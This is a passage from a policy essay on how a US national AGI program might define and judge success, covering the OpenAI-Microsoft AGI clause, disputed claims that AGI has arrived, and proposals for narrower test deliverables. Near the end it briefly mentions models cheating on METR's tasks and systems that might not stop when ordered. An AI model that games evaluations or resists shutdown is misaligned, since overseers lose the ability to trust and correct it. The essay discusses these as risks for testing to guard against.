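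- **2023:** Under an agreement that the press reported a year later, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems were able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors.
- **October 2025:** An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft's license now runs through 2032.

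The April announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concludes from it that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge reads it the same way. If they are right, the current contract has no test for AGI.

The charter's definition is closest to what most people would want from an AGI program, but what counts as "most economically valuable work" changes as machines take over jobs. When a machine does a job almost for free, employers stop paying people much to do it, so the job accounts for little of the economy's value. The most valuable work left would then be whatever people still do better. A government could avoid this by using a fixed list of jobs and their wages from, say, 2025, as statisticians use a standard population to compare cancer death rates.

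Profit is far easier to count, but it is a poor proxy for intelligence. Hendrycks and his coauthors point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A company could also reach $100 billion in profit sooner by raising its prices. Because the reported test was the *ability* to generate the profit, OpenAI might have been able to claim success based on a forecast.

The panel of experts was an improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it. But a panel still needs a standard to apply. The two companies had more money at stake in this question than anyone, and they seem to have replaced the AGI test with fixed dates. They may have had other reasons for the change, since OpenAI also gained the right to sell through other cloud companies. Still, Congress would be unwise to write into law a test that two well-advised companies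 no longer want in a contract.

### Who says that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6, 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) connects the claim with OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra, which runs on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was the second time he had declared it that year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions."

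The consultancy Forrester reached the same conclusion as Huang by different reasoning. Unlike Huang, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* relies on published criteria, which the firm released in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by teaching itself, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages requires a system to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is less than most people would expect of something called general. Forrester also concedes that Astra barely passes on self-learning, and calls collaboration "the thin leg."

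Forrester's main evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve. Leading AI models were scoring about 1% on it six months earlier. Astra scored 62.7% with the test organizers' harness, the software that connects a model to a task, and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved the model's memory. A program with a target of 90% on this test would therefore have succeeded or failed depending on which harness the judge accepted.

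Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus coauthored *A Definition of AGI*, but in this argument he used ten requirements from a bet, some of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Marcus's objection to Huang still holds, because a claim without a definition can't be checked. But Marcus would be more convincing if he used the test he helped write and published Astra's score.

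### Arguments for and against a national project

The best-known case for a government project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. In his view, startups cannot protect their secrets from Chinese spies, a technology this powerful needs a government chain of command, and a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. He also expects AGI to speed up AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence, so a project on his plan would have no reason to stop at the commission's first threshold. His point about spies is strong, but the government could help companies guard their models without racing to build AGI itself.

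Other advocates, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, have proposed Apollo as a better model than the Manhattan Project. Apollo is clearly better for oversight, since NASA spent its money in public. But that openness was useful largely because everyone knew what a Moon landing would look like, and an AGI program run in public would still lack such a recognizable endpoint.

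*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), by John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, examines when such a project could work at all. It argues that a crash program would greatly speed up AGI only once researchers understood the problem well enough to have a clear roadmap. The scientists who opposed the 1971 cancer campaign made much the same argument about basic science. Levin and Maas wanted research into how close that point was, because governments that thought it had come might suddenly turn to secrecy. Today, researchers may have such a roadmap for some types of task but not others. Developers have a fairly reliable method for tasks with checkable answers, but METR's results suggest that they have no comparable one for tasks that need judgment, and the commission's definition requires both.

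Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that AGI would differ from the atomic bomb, whose effect was immediate and obvious to anyone. They expect AI to change the economy only as businesses learn to use it, which takes years, so companies and governments could not tell from an announcement of AGI what to do. They are probably right about the economy, but their argument is weaker for uses that do not depend on millions of businesses, such as an attack on a power grid. Hendrycks and his coauthors list AI that can carry out such attacks, or design a pandemic virus, as types distinct from AGI that could arrive before or after it. If so, a program that monitored only for AGI might miss the capabilities that matter most to national security.

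In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should pursue several more specific goals instead of AGI. They warn that the term creates an illusion of consensus, and that goals can prevail through luck and incentives instead of merit. The campaign to conquer cancer supports the first warning, but a shared term also helps raise money, and several specific goals might have raised less in 1971.

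The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the race. In a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that wins the race would lose along with everyone else. He would rather have safety standards and "tool AI," controllable systems built for particular jobs. Aschenbrenner hopes that a lead would give the leader time to work on safety, but that depends on the leader slowing down, and the leaders of the bomb project did not stop when Germany surrendered. Tegmark also needs a definition of AGI, because a rule against building it requires a test for whether someone has built it. He too is a coauthor of *A Definition of AGI*, which suggests that people can agree on a test for AGI even if they disagree about whether to build it.

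### Steering by measured progress

Supporters of a program can reply that it does not need a final definition. Managers could measure progress every few months, put more money into methods that work and drop the rest. DARPA's success with parallel computers in the 1980s provides some support for this.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could manage an AGI program, because managers who saw GPT-5's scores would know to work on long-term memory. It is much less helpful for deciding how much to spend in total or when to stop. The AGI score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and the score would reach 100% in early 2029. But the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero throughout, and nobody can predict from the trend in the total when that problem will be solved.

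Measures also become outdated. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR had to write longer ones. An agency in charge of both the program and its measures could present each new set of tasks as a new stage of the work and extend the program indefinitely. Engineers could also prepare too narrowly for the next test, as they did with DARPA's land vehicle. Having outside evaluators write new tasks in secret would reduce both risks.

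### Money, oversight and the end of a race

Without a completion criterion, no one could say what an AGI program should cost. Multiyear contracts would make this worse, since the government would have to pay for inputs such as data centers and staff for years before anyone could judge the result. The ambiguity could also hurt the program's supporters. A member of Congress seeking to cancel it could quote Huang to argue that AGI had arrived, while the program's director quoted Marcus to argue that it had not.

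It would be just as hard to tell who had won. Either the United States or China could announce that it had achieved AGI, using a test it had chosen itself, and the other could reject the claim. If Huang was right, the United States won in September 2026. Yet in November the USCC and the House committee were still warning about Chinese AI as though the race had not ended.

They had good reasons to keep worrying. The House committee found that Chinese models perform close to the best, and that much of this apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A country that reaches AGI first could therefore lose its lead quickly. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops. That is a better question than who gets there first, because the purpose of the race to AGI is power.

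The uncertainty could also make a race more dangerous. A Moon landing could end the space race, but two governments that cannot tell when an AGI program is finished may each suspect that the other has secretly finished, and keep going.

### The missing safe return

Kennedy's target required NASA to bring the astronaut back alive, but the commission's definition has no equivalent requirement. A system that outperformed everyone at every task would satisfy it even if nobody could control the system or a spy had already copied it.

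Congress could add a safety condition, but a machine's safety is harder to observe than an astronaut's safe return. Suppose the law required a system to stop when ordered, and testers gave the order 1,000 times without a failure. They could then be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At a million orders a day, that would still allow up to about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in real use as it does in tests. That isn't a safe assumption, because METR already has to check whether models have cheated on its tasks.

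Even an imperfect safety condition would change how managers behave, as the requirement to return astronauts safely did at NASA. If the target were capability alone, an AGI program manager who delayed a system for six months of safety tests would be behind schedule.

### Several smaller targets

A national AGI program could use a scale instead of a single finish line. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which rate systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A scale lets officials report partial progress honestly, but somebody would still have to decide which level ends the program.

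Congress could instead pay for several narrower results, each with its own judge. The examples below are hypothetical, and setting the figures would require expert advice.

| Deliverable | Test agreed in advance | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage for advanced models | A professional intrusion team fails to copy a model in six months | A government security agency outside the program |
| Repair of public software | The system finds and fixes 90% of the flaws that testers plant in copies of water and power companies' software | The companies and testers they choose |
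| Faster reactor engineering | Teams with the system finish a design task in half the time that other teams need, with no more errors | Staff of the nuclear regulator |
| Reliable shutdown | The system stops in all of 3,000 unannounced trials | Testers whom the developer does not pay |

Each item on this list could fail without causing the others to fail, and an auditor could tell which one had. Congress could also compare each item's cost with its value, which is impossible for AGI as a whole. People who disagree about AGI could support the same list. For example, Aschenbrenner wants secure storage, and Tegmark wants tools that people control.

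A list like this has drawbacks. Officials could choose tests they already expect to pass, and engineers could prepare for the tests and neglect everything else. It would also attract fewer headlines than a new Manhattan Project. Advocates of a race would add that a truly general system could do all these jobs and thousands more, so a country that concentrated on small targets would fall behind one that pursued AGI directly.

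That last objection is weaker because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already building general systems without a national program, and they have strong commercial reasons to continue. Public money would probably do more good where companies have less to gain, such as in shutdown tests and repairs to a small town's water system. Once the repairs were done, the town could keep the system and Congress could close the program that had paid for them.
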